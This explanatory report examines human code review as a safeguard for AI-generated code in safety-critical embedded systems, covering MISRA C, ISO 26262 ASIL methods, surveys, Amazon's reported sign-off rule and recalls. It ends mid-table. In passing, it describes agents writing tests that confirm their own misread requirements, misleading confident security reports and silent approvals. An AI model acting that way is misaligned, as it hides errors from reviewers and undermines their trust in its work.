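# Human review as the final safeguard for AI-generated code in safety-critical embedded software

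## Safety-critical embedded software, code review and the arrival of AI-written code

Embedded software, or firmware, is built into a device to read its sensors and drive its hardware. Cars run it on dozens of small computers, and infusion pumps, lifts and factory controllers depend on it too. Some of it is safety-critical, meaning a fault can injure or kill someone. Before accepting a change to such software, manufacturers usually have a person other than the author read it, a practice called code review. Large language models (programs that produce text and code by predicting what comes next) now write part of the code, and many firms count on this human review to catch the models' mistakes. How much a reviewer can catch depends on the kind of software and on the other checks used alongside review.

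### How embedded software differs from a web service

*Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) describes embedded systems as dedicated computing units that work under strict limits on resources, timing and safety. If a web service runs short of memory, its operators can rent another server, but the chip in a brake controller has a fixed amount of working memory, often less than a megabyte, and nobody can add more once the part has left the factory. Embedded programmers therefore tend to reserve all the memory a program needs when it starts and avoid requesting more while it runs.

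Embedded software also has deadlines. A web page that loads a second late annoys the user, but a control loop that must adjust a valve every five milliseconds has failed if it takes seven, even if it computed the right value. The loop's worst-case time matters more than its average, because a loop that averages three milliseconds still fails the one time it takes seven.

Embedded code also controls hardware directly. It writes to registers, which are memory addresses wired to physical parts, so changing a single bit can start a motor. The hardware can also send an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor suspend the running code, possibly halfway through a calculation, and start another routine. Someone reading the source code cannot see the circuit or when an interrupt will arrive.

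Mistakes in embedded software are hard to correct after release. A carmaker may have to recall vehicles over a bad release, while a web team can withdraw one in minutes. Some cars accept updates over the air, but the maker still has to verify a changed safety function before sending it out. Products also stay in service for a long time. Engineers in Sun and Staron's study spoke of supporting vehicles and other systems for ten years or more.

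Safety-critical embedded software falls under functional safety, which means freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The main standards are IEC 61508 for general machinery, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft.

### One change, from requirement to vehicle

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO built for automotive work. The paper includes a sample function that checks engine data and is short enough to follow through the whole process. The function is labelled ASIL-D, the most demanding safety rating in ISO 26262.

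The change begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the software must do. Here, the function must check that engine speed stays between 800 and 6000 revolutions per minute. The requirement has its own identifier and is stored in a database of requirements. A single vehicle can have hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025).

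In the design step that follows, engineers decide which module performs the check, what data it receives and what it returns. In the sample, a diagram shows the function calling a separate range check. Someone then writes the function, which first checks that it has received data, then compares the speed with the two limits and reports an error if the speed lies outside them. A comment in the code cites the requirement's identifier. Engineers call this link traceability, and reviewers and certifiers use it to find out why a piece of code exists.

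In the review, a second person reads the function alongside its requirement and design, and checks whether the limits are right, whether 6000 itself is allowed, and what the function reports when data are missing. Static analysis, in which a tool checks the source code without running it, looks for other problems, such as a variable that the program reads before it has a value. Many teams run the tool before the review so that the reviewer doesn't have to look for such problems.

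Testing starts with a unit test, which runs the function by itself on chosen inputs, here perhaps 799, 800, 6000 and 6001. An integration test then runs it with the surrounding modules and may show that the calling module ignores the error report. Finally, the team runs the software on the real controller, often with a simulator supplying the electrical signals an engine would produce, and later in a vehicle. These runs may reveal that the sensor delivers speed in a different unit, or that the extra check makes another task miss its deadline.

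The checking takes a lot of effort. Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) draws on 466 responses from automotive professionals, collected between September and December 2025. Verification and validation were the most time-consuming activity, at 44%, and 36% of respondents struggled to meet safety requirements and prove that they had done so, as the trade magazine Design Solutions reported. Perforce sells code-checking tools, so it has some interest in this result.

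### What MISRA C is

Much embedded software is written in C or C++. In JetBrains' *The State of Embedded Development 2025* (2025), 37% of the professionals favoured C++ and 33% favoured C. Both languages give the programmer close control of memory, but neither prevents a program from writing past the end of an array. Use of Rust, a newer language whose design prevents many such errors, is growing slowly. According to Perforce, its share of use in automotive work rose from 9% in 2025 to 11% in 2026.

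MISRA C is a set of guidelines for using C in critical systems. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a British industry group, first published it in 1998 and has revised it several times. The guidelines restrict parts of the language whose effects programmers easily misjudge. For example, they bar the standard functions for requesting memory while a program runs. They also bar recursion, where a function calls itself, because it makes memory use hard to bound. Static analysis tools can check many of the rules, but others need human judgement. A team may depart from most of the rules if it documents the reason. In the Perforce survey, 61% of respondents named MISRA as their top coding standard.

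Following the MISRA rules does not make a program correct. If the programmer of the engine check types 8000 instead of 6000, the function can still satisfy every rule, but it will accept speeds that the requirement excludes.

Zinovyeva and colleagues encountered a subtler form of the same problem when they ran simplified pattern checkers they had written, inspired by established automotive standards, on 574 C functions. AUMOVIO's own production code averaged 2.45 coding-rule violations per function and the best AI configuration averaged 1.22, but the lower score is not evidence of safer code. The human engineers had often left out a check for missing data because the calling code already guaranteed that the data were there. The checkers analyzed one function at a time, so they counted each omission as a violation. The models put such checks everywhere, and the extra checks take up code space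 and complicate timing analysis.

### The forms of review

The everyday form of code review is the pull-request review. The author proposes a change through a shared code platform, which displays the added and deleted lines. One or more colleagues read them when they have time, leave comments, and approve the change or ask for another version. Automated checks usually run alongside. This kind of review is quick and needs no meeting, but reviewers have to look up the surrounding code themselves.

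In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through the code and explains it. This works well for sharing knowledge, but the listeners follow the author's account of the code, including any mistaken assumptions in it.

Inspection is the most formal of the three. Michael Fagan described it in 1976 from experience at IBM, in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development*. Fagan's usual team had four people: a moderator who ran the process, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. The work went through five stages:

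1. Overview: the designer explains the design to the team.
2. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, with the help of lists of common errors.
3. Inspection: one member paraphrases the code aloud while the others look for errors. The moderator records and classifies each error, and the team leaves the solutions for later.
4. Rework: the author fixes the errors.
5. Follow-up: the moderator checks the fixes. If the author has reworked more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspects it again.

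Fagan also limited how fast a team should read. Fagan inspections record who prepared and what they found, but they take several people hours, and most software teams today use pull requests instead. A reviewer can approve a pull request after carefully studying the requirement or after only glancing at the changed lines, and the approval doesn't show which.

AI-generated code does not fit well into any of the three. Walk-throughs and inspections rely on an author who can explain why the code is written as it is. When a model writes the code, the closest substitute is the developer who prompted it, who may also be reading the code for the first time.

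### What the AI tools do now

The simplest tools finish a line or a function while the developer types. With AUMOVIO's assistant, the developer supplies a function's name and inputs, its documentation, the text of the linked requirements and any design diagram, and the tool writes the body. This took about 15 to 110 seconds, depending on the model. The assistant can also edit existing code, and a separate command checks any code, including human-written code, against the rule sets. Zinovyeva and colleagues gave developers direct control of that command because they think a model is poorly placed to judge which parts of its own output need scrutiny.

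An agent is a language model that can also take actions through other software. It opens files, edits them, runs the compiler, reads the error messages and tries again. Claude Code, Codex and Cline are agents, and one instruction can lead them to change many files. AUMOVIO's developers used their assistant inside Cline.

Sun and Staron spoke with ten senior experts at four embedded companies, in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. The electronics company was moving towards several agents working in sequence, much as its teams do, and an engineer there said that a model "becomes much better" with access to the compiler. The energy-control company used custom agents for unit testing. The machinery company was more cautious. Its internal policies blocked external AI tools, and a participant said that developers had to rewrite generated code rather than use it as it was.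 Sun and Staron also report that long-lived products pose a particular difficulty, because a firm can archive the compiler it used ten years ago but has no comparable way to archive an outside vendor's language model.

In their survey, Petrovic and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich describe a longer process. A model condenses requirements and regulations into a formal description, engineers check it for gaps and contradictions, and a model then generates code from it. The first code is usually for a simulator, so that the team can watch the function work before running it on the target hardware. A human expert still checks for wrong results, although they also note newer methods that use several models to reduce the need for one.

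The size of a change matters a great deal to the reviewer. A reviewer can view a single generated function on one screen beside its requirement, while an agent's change may span a dozen files and include new tests written by the same model.

### How far AI-generated code has reached products

The most quoted figures come from RunSafe Security, a company that sells protection for embedded software. It surveyed more than 200 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Cox's *New RunSafe Security Report* (2025) states that 80.5% of respondents were using AI tools in embedded development and 83.5% had deployed AI-generated code to production systems.

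Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* counts both broad use and use in limited cases as "deployed", and reports that nearly half of respondents had AI-generated code in multiple systems. A firm with one generated routine in a diagnostic display would count the same as a firm that generates most of its motor control code. Neither account separates safety functions from the rest, or shows how much of the generated code people rewrote before release.

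Some of the survey's figures also seem inconsistent. More respondents had deployed AI-generated code than were currently using AI tools, perhaps because some had stopped using the tools, counted code from suppliers, or interpreted the question loosely. Only 19% cited code generation as a use of AI, behind testing at 28%, which is hard to reconcile with 83.5% having deployed AI-generated code unless respondents were naming their main use.

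In a second vendor survey, Black Duck (2025), which sells application security products, surveyed 785 development and security professionals and also found wide use of AI tools, with nearly nine in ten organizations using AI coding assistants. This does not show how much AI-written code reached products. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, a vendor's survey of software developers in general, puts AI's share of committed code (code recorded in a project's shared history) at 65%. That figure should not be assumed to hold for the software in brakes and pumps.

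General Motors chief executive Mary Barra told investors on the company's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that AI generates nearly 90% of the code its autonomy team writes, according to Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026). The headline applies this figure to Super Cruise code, but Barra was describing the team's output, which may include simulation and internal tools. The hands-off driving system the team is working on is still in development and due in 2028.

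University researchers have less of a stake in the answer, but their studies are too small to supply a percentage. Petrovic and colleagues had nine respondents, seven of them from industry. All nine used generative AI, and most used it for some kind of code generation. Sun and Staron's ten experts came from companies already exploring AI, so they cannot represent the industry as a whole.

AI coding tools, then, seem to be common in embedded firms, and some AI-generated code seems to be running in products. How much of it performs functions with a high safety rating is unknown. The AUMOVIO pilot does not answer this question, even though it took place on active production projects. Nine developers used the assistant for two weeks, four of them daily and four rarely, but Zinovyeva and colleagues did not record whether anyone committed the generated code or how much they edited it first.

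## What it means for human review to be the final safeguard

A firm that calls human review its final safeguard against AI errors could mean that review comes after every other check, that it is the last check with a real chance of catching an error, even if other checks follow, or that the reviewer is the last person to take responsibility for the code. Any one of these can be true without the others.

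### Three senses of "final"

In regulated development, human review is rarely the last step. In safety-critical automotive work, as Zinovyeva and colleagues describe it, engineers review every change before anyone can commit it, and integration tests and runs on the real controller come later. A web team, by contrast, may release a change minutes after a colleague approves it.

Review can still be the last check that could catch a particular error, because a test reveals only the kinds of error it was designed to reveal. For example, the engine check from the AUMOVIO work must accept speeds from 800 to 6000 revolutions per minute. Suppose the speed sensor sometimes freezes and keeps reporting 2500 while the real speed changes. Suppose also that engineers overlooked this failure when they analyzed how parts can fail, before writing the requirements, so no requirement mentions it.

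A model now writes the function from the requirement, and the function accepts a speed reading frozen at 2500 as valid. The unit tests at 799, 800, 6000 and 6001 all pass, because the tester took those inputs from the same requirement. Static analysis finds nothing, since the code breaks no rule. The runs on the controller also pass, because the simulator supplies a healthy signal. Feeding faulty signals to the controller could reveal the error, but only if someone had thought to include a frozen reading. Otherwise, the last real chance of finding it is a reviewer who has seen such a sensor freeze and asks what happens when the reading stops changing. That chance isn't very good, because the code matches the requirement, and checking for that match is the reviewer's main job.

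Something similar can happen when an agent writes the tests as well as the code. If the agent misreads "800 to 6000" as excluding 6000, its function will reject 6000 and its test will check that 6000 is rejected, so the test will pass every time the team runs it.

### Approval as detection and approval as accountability

A reviewer's approval of a change can be evidence that someone looked for errors and would probably have noticed a serious one. It can also identify who is accountable for the change. Firms want both, but a reviewer can be accountable for a change without having noticed anything.

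People expect human review to survive in large part because someone must be accountable, and a tool cannot be. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a study of how practitioners see the future of code review, respondents repeatedly said that human oversight would remain necessary, and some mentioned legal exposure and organizational responsibility. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, regulators do not accept "the AI did it" as the root cause of a defect, and they expect a qualified person to be responsible for every design decision.

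These are good reasons for having a human signature, but they give little indication of how many errors the signer will catch. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a process in which agents do much of the reviewing and humans keep the sole authority to accept a change. It also warns that an agent could write a confident but misleading security report, and a developer who relies on it too heavily could approve the change without checking. The error would get through, and it would be hard to decide who is liable.

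Someone can also be accountable for an agent's actions without approving them. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, favours keeping whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approves each step. Amazon's logs record that an agent acted on a named person's behalf, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. The article also reports IBM's warning that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", where the human is there mainly to take the blame.

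Responsibility may make a reviewer more careful, and reviewers seem to care who owns a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing pull requests in ordinary software. Unclear ownership was a prominent reason to pause a review for 29.3% of them when AI had written the change, compared with 14.6% when a person had. But a careful reviewer can still lack the knowledge needed to find a fault. For example, a reviewer who is personally liable for the engine check may not know that the sensor can freeze.

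### The argument in five premises

The argument for relying on a human reviewer to detect the AI's errors needs five premises:

1. The error is visible in what the reviewer is shown.
2. The reviewer judges the code independently of how competent the AI appears.
3. The reviewer has enough time and attention.
4. The reviewer knows what the code must do.
5. The other checks fail on different errors.

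A reviewer can catch an error only if it is in front of them and they can judge it independently, have enough time, and know what the code is for. The premise about other checks concerns the errors the reviewer misses.

Human review can catch an error only if the reviewer can see it, and the error may lie outside the lines that changed. Suppose an agent adds a diagnostic routine that takes two milliseconds to run. Every line of the routine is correct, but a control loop in another file now misses its five-millisecond deadline. To test whether reviewers can see such an error, a firm could give skilled reviewers the usual screen and unlimited time. If none of them can find it, more diligence will not help.

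**Independent judgement.** AI-generated code often looks competent, with tidy names and helpful comments, and the tool that wrote it may have been right for weeks. Reviewers would not be judging independently if they approved the same faulty function more often when it came with a confident explanation or from a tool with a good record. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. This is somewhat reassuring, but these are self-reports, and reviewers who are wary of AI in general can still miss a specific error.

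If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as their queue grows, a firm cannot rely on the catch rate it measured when the queue was short. Brandwine thinks that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but are "pretty quickly" doing a poor job. Approving an action is usually quicker than reading code, so the decline may be different for code review.

**Reviewers must know what the code has to do.** As the frozen sensor shows, having the requirement open in another window is not enough. This knowledge may matter more when the code is AI-generated. In the same survey, 55.2% of respondents counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving an AI-written change, against 28.5% for a human-written one, and they put less weight on test coverage. That is sensible if the model also wrote the tests, but it makes approval depend more on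 what the reviewer knows. One simple check is to ask reviewers, before they open the code, to write down what the function should do at its limits, with missing data and after a sensor fault. A reviewer who cannot do this can only check whether the code looks reasonable.

Zinovyeva and colleagues point out that safety-critical review relies on independence, meaning that a different party controls the check. This stops an agent from skipping the check on its own work, but two separately controlled checks can still miss the same error, for example if the reviewer and the tester work from the same incomplete requirement. The premise that reviewers and tests miss different errors would be false if the errors reviewers missed were harder than average for the tests to catch.

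*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, but it accepts that a model may overlook the kind of flaw it tends to write. Its main remedy for missed defects is to run several agents, possibly based on different models, and require them to agree. It also concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a model may silently approve. Rahman and colleagues' figures partly support this. When some uncertainty remained, 43.9% of their respondents would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one, but more than half would not block the AI-written change.

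### The arithmetic of layered checks

Safety engineers use several checks because each catches some of the errors the others miss. The benefit depends heavily on whether the checks miss the same errors, as a small calculation with invented figures shows.

Suppose a program contains 100 defects. Static analysis catches 50% of them, review 60% and testing 70%. If the checks are independent, meaning that getting past one check doesn't change a defect's chance of getting past the next, static analysis leaves 50 defects, review leaves 20 of those, and testing leaves 6.

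Now suppose that 20 of the 100 defects are difficult to catch, such as those caused by a missing requirement, and that each check catches only 10% of these. To keep the same averages, static analysis must catch 60% of the other 80 defects, review 72.5% and testing 85%.

| Defects remaining | All 100, independent checks | 80 ordinary defects | 20 difficult defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20 |
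| After static analysis | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| After review | 20 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| After testing | 6 | 1.3 | 14.6 |

About 16 defects now escape instead of 6, but a firm that measured only the averages would still expect 6, because every check has the same average as before.

The difference is especially important for a check that people consider a last resort. In the second case, static analysis and testing alone would leave about 21 defects, roughly 16 of them difficult. A reviewer who catches 60% of all defects would catch only about 5 of those 21, or 24%. In the independent case, the same reviewer would catch 9 of the 15 remaining defects.

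In this example, improving the reviewer's ability to catch difficult defects helps more than improving their ability to catch ordinary ones. If the reviewer caught every ordinary defect, the number of defects escaping would fall only from about 16 to 15, because the other checks already catch most ordinary defects. If the reviewer instead caught half of the difficult defects, the number would fall to about 9. Real defects do not divide neatly into two kinds, and nobody knows the true proportions for AI-generated embedded code, so the example can't give a failure rate for any product.

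### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon reportedly turned to human review as a remedy for failures involving AI. The case concerns a retail website, where a failure loses orders and a team can quickly replace faulty code, so it is weak evidence of how well review would work for software in a car or a pump. It does illustrate why a firm might choose review and what review could have caught.

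Amazon held an engineering meeting on 10 March, after its shopping site went down for nearly six hours. The briefing note, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted changes. The reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

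Amazon disputed the report in a blog post the next day. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the claim that engineers working with AI faced new approval requirements was "false". In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not specify which. A company spokesperson separately denied the sign-off rule to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. It is therefore unclear whether the rule ever applied as reported.

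Several outlets also reported a broader measure that would last 90 days. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, critical changes in about 335 important retail systems would need stricter reviews and more documentation. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that two people had to review each change. Treadwell called the measures "controlled friction" and said that Amazon would also invest in more durable safeguards, some rule-based and some using AI agents. So even in these reports, the extra human review was partly a stopgap until those safeguards were in place.

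Another approval might not have prevented the failures. If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, a senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the error. NDTV also reported that an outage on 5 March, in which 6.3 million orders were lost, followed a change that engineers had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. A stricter review rule would have helped there only if engineers could not bypass it.

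Human review also depends on having people to do it. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) criticized a similar remedy, mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, which was proposed after an earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business. Quinn objected that this relies on the people Amazon had been laying off by the thousands. Quinn is a sharp critic of the company, but the objection is fair, because each new approval takes up an experienced engineer's time.

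### The record of incidents

As of December 2026, no public report appears to trace an accident or recall to AI-generated embedded code that a human reviewer had approved. Such a case may be recorded in a supplier's confidential files or in a report that is hard to find.

A recall can be listed as an AI incident even if AI did not write the faulty code. The OECD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Vehicles Due to AI Braking System Malfunction* (2026) describes a software defect that caused unexpected braking and led to four crashes and four injuries. The OECD's monitor counts this as an AI incident because the collision-avoidance system uses AI to interpret camera images. The monitor also lists a recall of about 4.4 million vehicles over a trailer module that could lose its lights and brakes, in the OECD's *Ford Recalls Over 4 Million Vehicles* (2026). It includes this recall because the module belongs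 to "an AI system or advanced software", a description broad enough to cover much of a modern car. AI generated both summaries, so they are weak evidence about causes.

The nearest embedded case involves Coldcard, a small device that stores the keys to its owner's bitcoin. The device is not safety-critical, and the case is almost the reverse of the one in question. ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026) reports that a mistake in March 2021 made the firmware generate secret keys with a predictable software routine instead of the chip's hardware random number generator. In July 2026 attackers stole about $70 million of bitcoin in 41 minutes, and the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) puts the total above $100 million.

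The mistake predates today's AI coding tools, so this is not a failure of AI-generated code. But the firmware had been open to public inspection for about five years, and an AI review commissioned by the maker before the theft also missed the flaw, as the law firm Irwin Mitchell notes. According to the OECD's summary, the flaw lay in the interaction between software components. A person or model reading one component at a time can easily miss such an error.

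Low use probably does not explain the lack of known incidents. TechNadu's *Embedded Software Faces Critical AI Governance Risks, 2025 Report Finds* reports that AI coding assistants are already common in embedded firms, and that over 21% of the organizations in Black Duck's survey lacked confidence that they could stop AI-generated code from introducing vulnerabilities or defects. Reviewers and later tests may be catching the serious errors. Firms may also be keeping most AI-generated code out of safety functions, or the products containing it may be too new for rare faults to have appeared.

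Such incidents may also have happened without anyone identifying them. Recall notices tell people which products are affected and what to do about them. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)*, published in September 2026, covers about 20,160 breathing devices with defective firmware. A notice like this can do its job without identifying who or what wrote the faulty code. Unless the manufacturer recorded which functions a model wrote, its own investigators may also be unable to determine whether the faulty code came from a model.

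## What ASIL-rated development requires a review to catch

The engine check in the AUMOVIO sample is labeled ASIL-D. ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level, and development requirements get stricter from A to D. Functions that need only ordinary quality management are rated QM. The rating determines which code-checking methods the standard recommends and how strongly. It doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

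### How a function gets its rating

Engineers begin with a hazard and leave the software aside. They imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and score it on three factors:

| Factor | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death |
| Exposure | E1: the situation is very rare | E4: the situation is common, for example over 10% of driving time |
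| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

Each factor also has a class 0, for example for a malfunction that injures nobody, and a hazard with a 0 on any factor needs no ASIL. For all other hazards, the standard has a table of 36 combinations, which gives the same results as adding the three numbers. A total of 10, which only one combination reaches, gives ASIL D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower is QM.

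In one example of unintended acceleration, a fault opens the throttle while a car creeps through town and a pedestrian is crossing a few metres ahead. The pedestrian could die, so severity is S3. Drivers meet this kind of traffic on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. The brakes can usually hold a car against its engine, but the driver has perhaps a second to react, and the team judges that fewer than nine in ten would stop in time, so controllability is C3. The class numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. Another team might score the same event differently, since each class is a judgement.

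If the motor were so weak that at least 90% of drivers would stop in time, controllability would fall to C2, the total to 9 and the rating to ASIL C. Lowering severity or exposure by one class would have the same effect. Expecting the bug to be rare doesn't change the rating, because exposure describes how common the driving situation is, not how often the software fails. The team also may not count the protective functions it plans to add, because counting the engine check could lower the check's own rating.

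The team then writes a safety goal, such as preventing unintended acceleration, and the requirements derived from it inherit its rating. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm, 2018) applies this process to errant signals in diesel vehicles and derives five safety goals and 204 system safety requirements. A code reviewer usually works from one or two requirements and may never see the hazard behind them.

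### The recommended methods, from A to D

Part 6 of the standard covers software (ISO, 2018). ISO reviewed it in 2024 and left it unchanged. Part 6 lists methods for verifying a software unit, a piece of code small enough to test by itself, such as the engine check. In the table, ++ means highly recommended, + means recommended, and o means no recommendation for or against.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
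|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Pair-programming | + | + | + | + |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Control flow and data flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis by abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Requirements-based test, interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
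| Fault injection test, resource usage evaluation | + | + | + | ++ |
| Back-to-back test of model and code, if applicable | + | + | ++ | ++ |

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets a precise specification. Control flow analysis traces the order in which statements can run, and data flow analysis traces where values come from and go. Abstract interpretation works out which values a variable could take across all possible runs. In a fault injection test, engineers cause a failure on purpose and watch how the software responds.

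Inspection replaces the informal walk-through as the ASIL rises. Formal verification, the most rigorous method, is never more than "recommended", perhaps because so few teams could apply it to ordinary C code. Static code analysis and requirements-based tests have the highest grade at every level, so human reading was never meant to be the only check.

Summaries of this table can mislead. Those based on the 2011 edition give static code analysis a weaker grade at ASIL A and leave out pair-programming. Where a method has no grade, the standard neither recommends it nor advises against it, so a team may hold a walk-through at ASIL D, although it earns little credit for doing so. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, a row-by-row account of how one of the company's development processes meets the standard, explains a missing grade as "not recommended", which sounds like advice against the method.

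### Does the standard make human approval compulsory?

ISO 26262 raises its grade for inspection to "highly recommended" at ASIL B, which does not mean "mandatory". This grade is presumably why people sometimes claim that the standard makes human approval of code compulsory from ASIL B upwards.

The standard has two kinds of table. In tables where the entries are numbered (1, 2, 3), a team must apply all the methods recommended for its rating or justify a substitute. Entries that share a number and differ by letter (1a, 1b, 1c) are alternatives, and the team must apply an appropriate combination of them. It should prefer the higher-graded methods, and it must explain why its combination is sufficient. The verification methods are lettered, so a team must verify the unit and justify its choice of methods, but it can leave out inspection if its justification is good enough.

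NVIDIA makes wide use of this freedom. Its process uses SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language that lets a tool prove properties of the code. The company declines pair-programming on the grounds that its engineers live far apart, often work from home and write code at different speeds. It also omits some highly recommended methods. The team does not test a requirement if the tool has proved that the unit meets it. It also skips control flow and data flow analysis for units that have been proved sufficiently, even at ASIL C and D. An assessor could reject the company's arguments for these choices.

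In the same process, at least two people still review every change. Even when a unit is fully proved, someone checks by hand that its formal requirements are complete and correctly describe what it should do, and someone inspects the code against the language guidelines.

The claim misstates the standard's text but is nearly right in practice, because few teams have proofs to offer in place of inspection. A firm that wanted to skip inspection of an ASIL D function written in C would have to show that its other methods find what a human reviewer would have found, including a misread requirement.

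The inspection row covers a formal search for safety anomalies, so "approval" is also the wrong word for it. Permission to make a change falls under the change management rules in Part 8, where authorized people accept, reject or postpone a change request after studying its likely effects. Clicking "approve" on a pull request does not by itself amount to an inspection or to that decision.

### What the review has to establish

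Part 6 lists what the verification of a unit must provide evidence for. The team can divide the work among reading, tools and tests. For the engine check it looks like this:

- **Requirements and design.** The limits are 800 and 6000, both values are allowed, and the function calls the range check shown in the design.
- **Coding rules.** The sample returns early in two places, while Part 6 lists a single exit point per function among its design principles. MISRA C:2025 no longer applies its own single-exit rule, as Qt's *MISRA C:2025* points out, so the reviewer has to know which rule the project adopted.
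- **Interfaces.** The code must match the specification of the hardware it reads. If the sensor reports speed in steps of a quarter of a revolution per minute, a raw value of 6000 means only 1500 revolutions per minute, and the function will reject normal driving.
- **Unintended functionality.** The unit should do nothing that its requirements don't call for. This deserves attention with AI-generated code, since a model may add a plausible feature that nobody requested.
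- **Resources.** The unit must have enough memory and processor time. A reviewer can spot a large array, but NVIDIA uses separate steps to check how much of the stack (the memory that holds a function's temporary data) the software needs, first for the unit and again after integration.
- **Safety measures.** If the analysis of possible failures called for detecting a frozen sensor, the code that detects it must be there.

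Freedom from interference is harder to establish by reading. In ISO 26262 it means that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and break a safety requirement. It matters whenever software of different ratings shares a processor. Suppose a model generates a QM routine that logs diagnostic messages, and the routine writes one value past the end of its buffer. If the next memory location holds the engine speed, the ASIL D check will read a corrupted number even though its own code is unchanged.

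Software can interfere with another element in three ways. It can corrupt the element's memory, as the logging routine does. It can take processor time the element needs, or block the element from running. It can also disturb the exchange of information, for example by losing, repeating or delaying a message. If the team can't rule these out, it has to develop all the software involved to the highest rating present, so the logging routine would become ASIL D software too.

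Teams usually rule out interference between software components in the design of the whole system. A hardware memory protection unit can block writes outside a program's own area, and a watchdog timer can restart a processor that has stopped responding. A reviewer who reads a logging routine may well notice a write outside its own memory. But reading one function can't show that no other function interferes with it, and an agent's change to a QM file may never reach the people who review the ASIL D code.

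ISO 26262 lets a team divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, for instance an ordinary function developed to QM and a monitor developed to D. Firms have an incentive to rely on this separation, because they could let a model write the ordinary function and have people write the monitor. Safety would then depend on the monitor and on the evidence that the two elements are independent.

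### Code review is not a confirmation measure

Part 2 of the standard requires a different set of checks called confirmation measures. They include confirmation reviews of key documents, an audit of how the firm carried out its safety process, and an assessment of whether the product has achieved functional safety. Their independence has four levels:

| Level | Who carries out the measure |
|---|---|
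| I0 | The measure is advisable. If the firm carries it out, someone other than the author must do so |
| I1 | Someone other than the author, and the measure is obligatory |
| I2 | Someone outside the author's team, who reports to a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The audit and the assessment require independence level I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. A confirmation review of the hazard analysis requires I3 whatever the rating, because an error there would lower the standard of all the work that follows.

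None of these levels applies to the colleague who reads the engine check. Source code is not among the documents that need a confirmation review, and the code reviewer may sit next to the developer and report to the same manager. An independent assessor will look at the safety case (the firm's argument that the product is safe), the plans, and samples of the evidence. The assessor may confirm that the team held inspections and recorded the findings, but does not repeat the inspections. If a firm describes its AI-generated ASIL D code as "independently assessed", this probably means that someone outside the project examined the process and only team members read the code.

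### How the standard rates a development tool

The coding assistant also falls under ISO 26262. Part 8 requires a team to determine how much confidence it needs in each software tool it uses. This depends on how the team uses the tool, so the same assistant can get several ratings.

1. The team describes the use: what goes into the tool, what comes out, and what happens to the output.
2. It rates the tool impact. TI1 means that a malfunction could not possibly introduce an error into a safety-related product or cause the team to miss one. Everything else is TI2. An assistant that drafts slides for a meeting is TI1. One that writes the engine check is TI2, and so is one that writes its tests, because a bad test can hide an error.
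3. It rates tool error detection. TD1 means high confidence that the team will prevent or detect a malfunction of the tool and the faulty output it causes, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases. The team may count later steps in its process, such as reviews and tests.
4. It looks up the tool confidence level, or TCL:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
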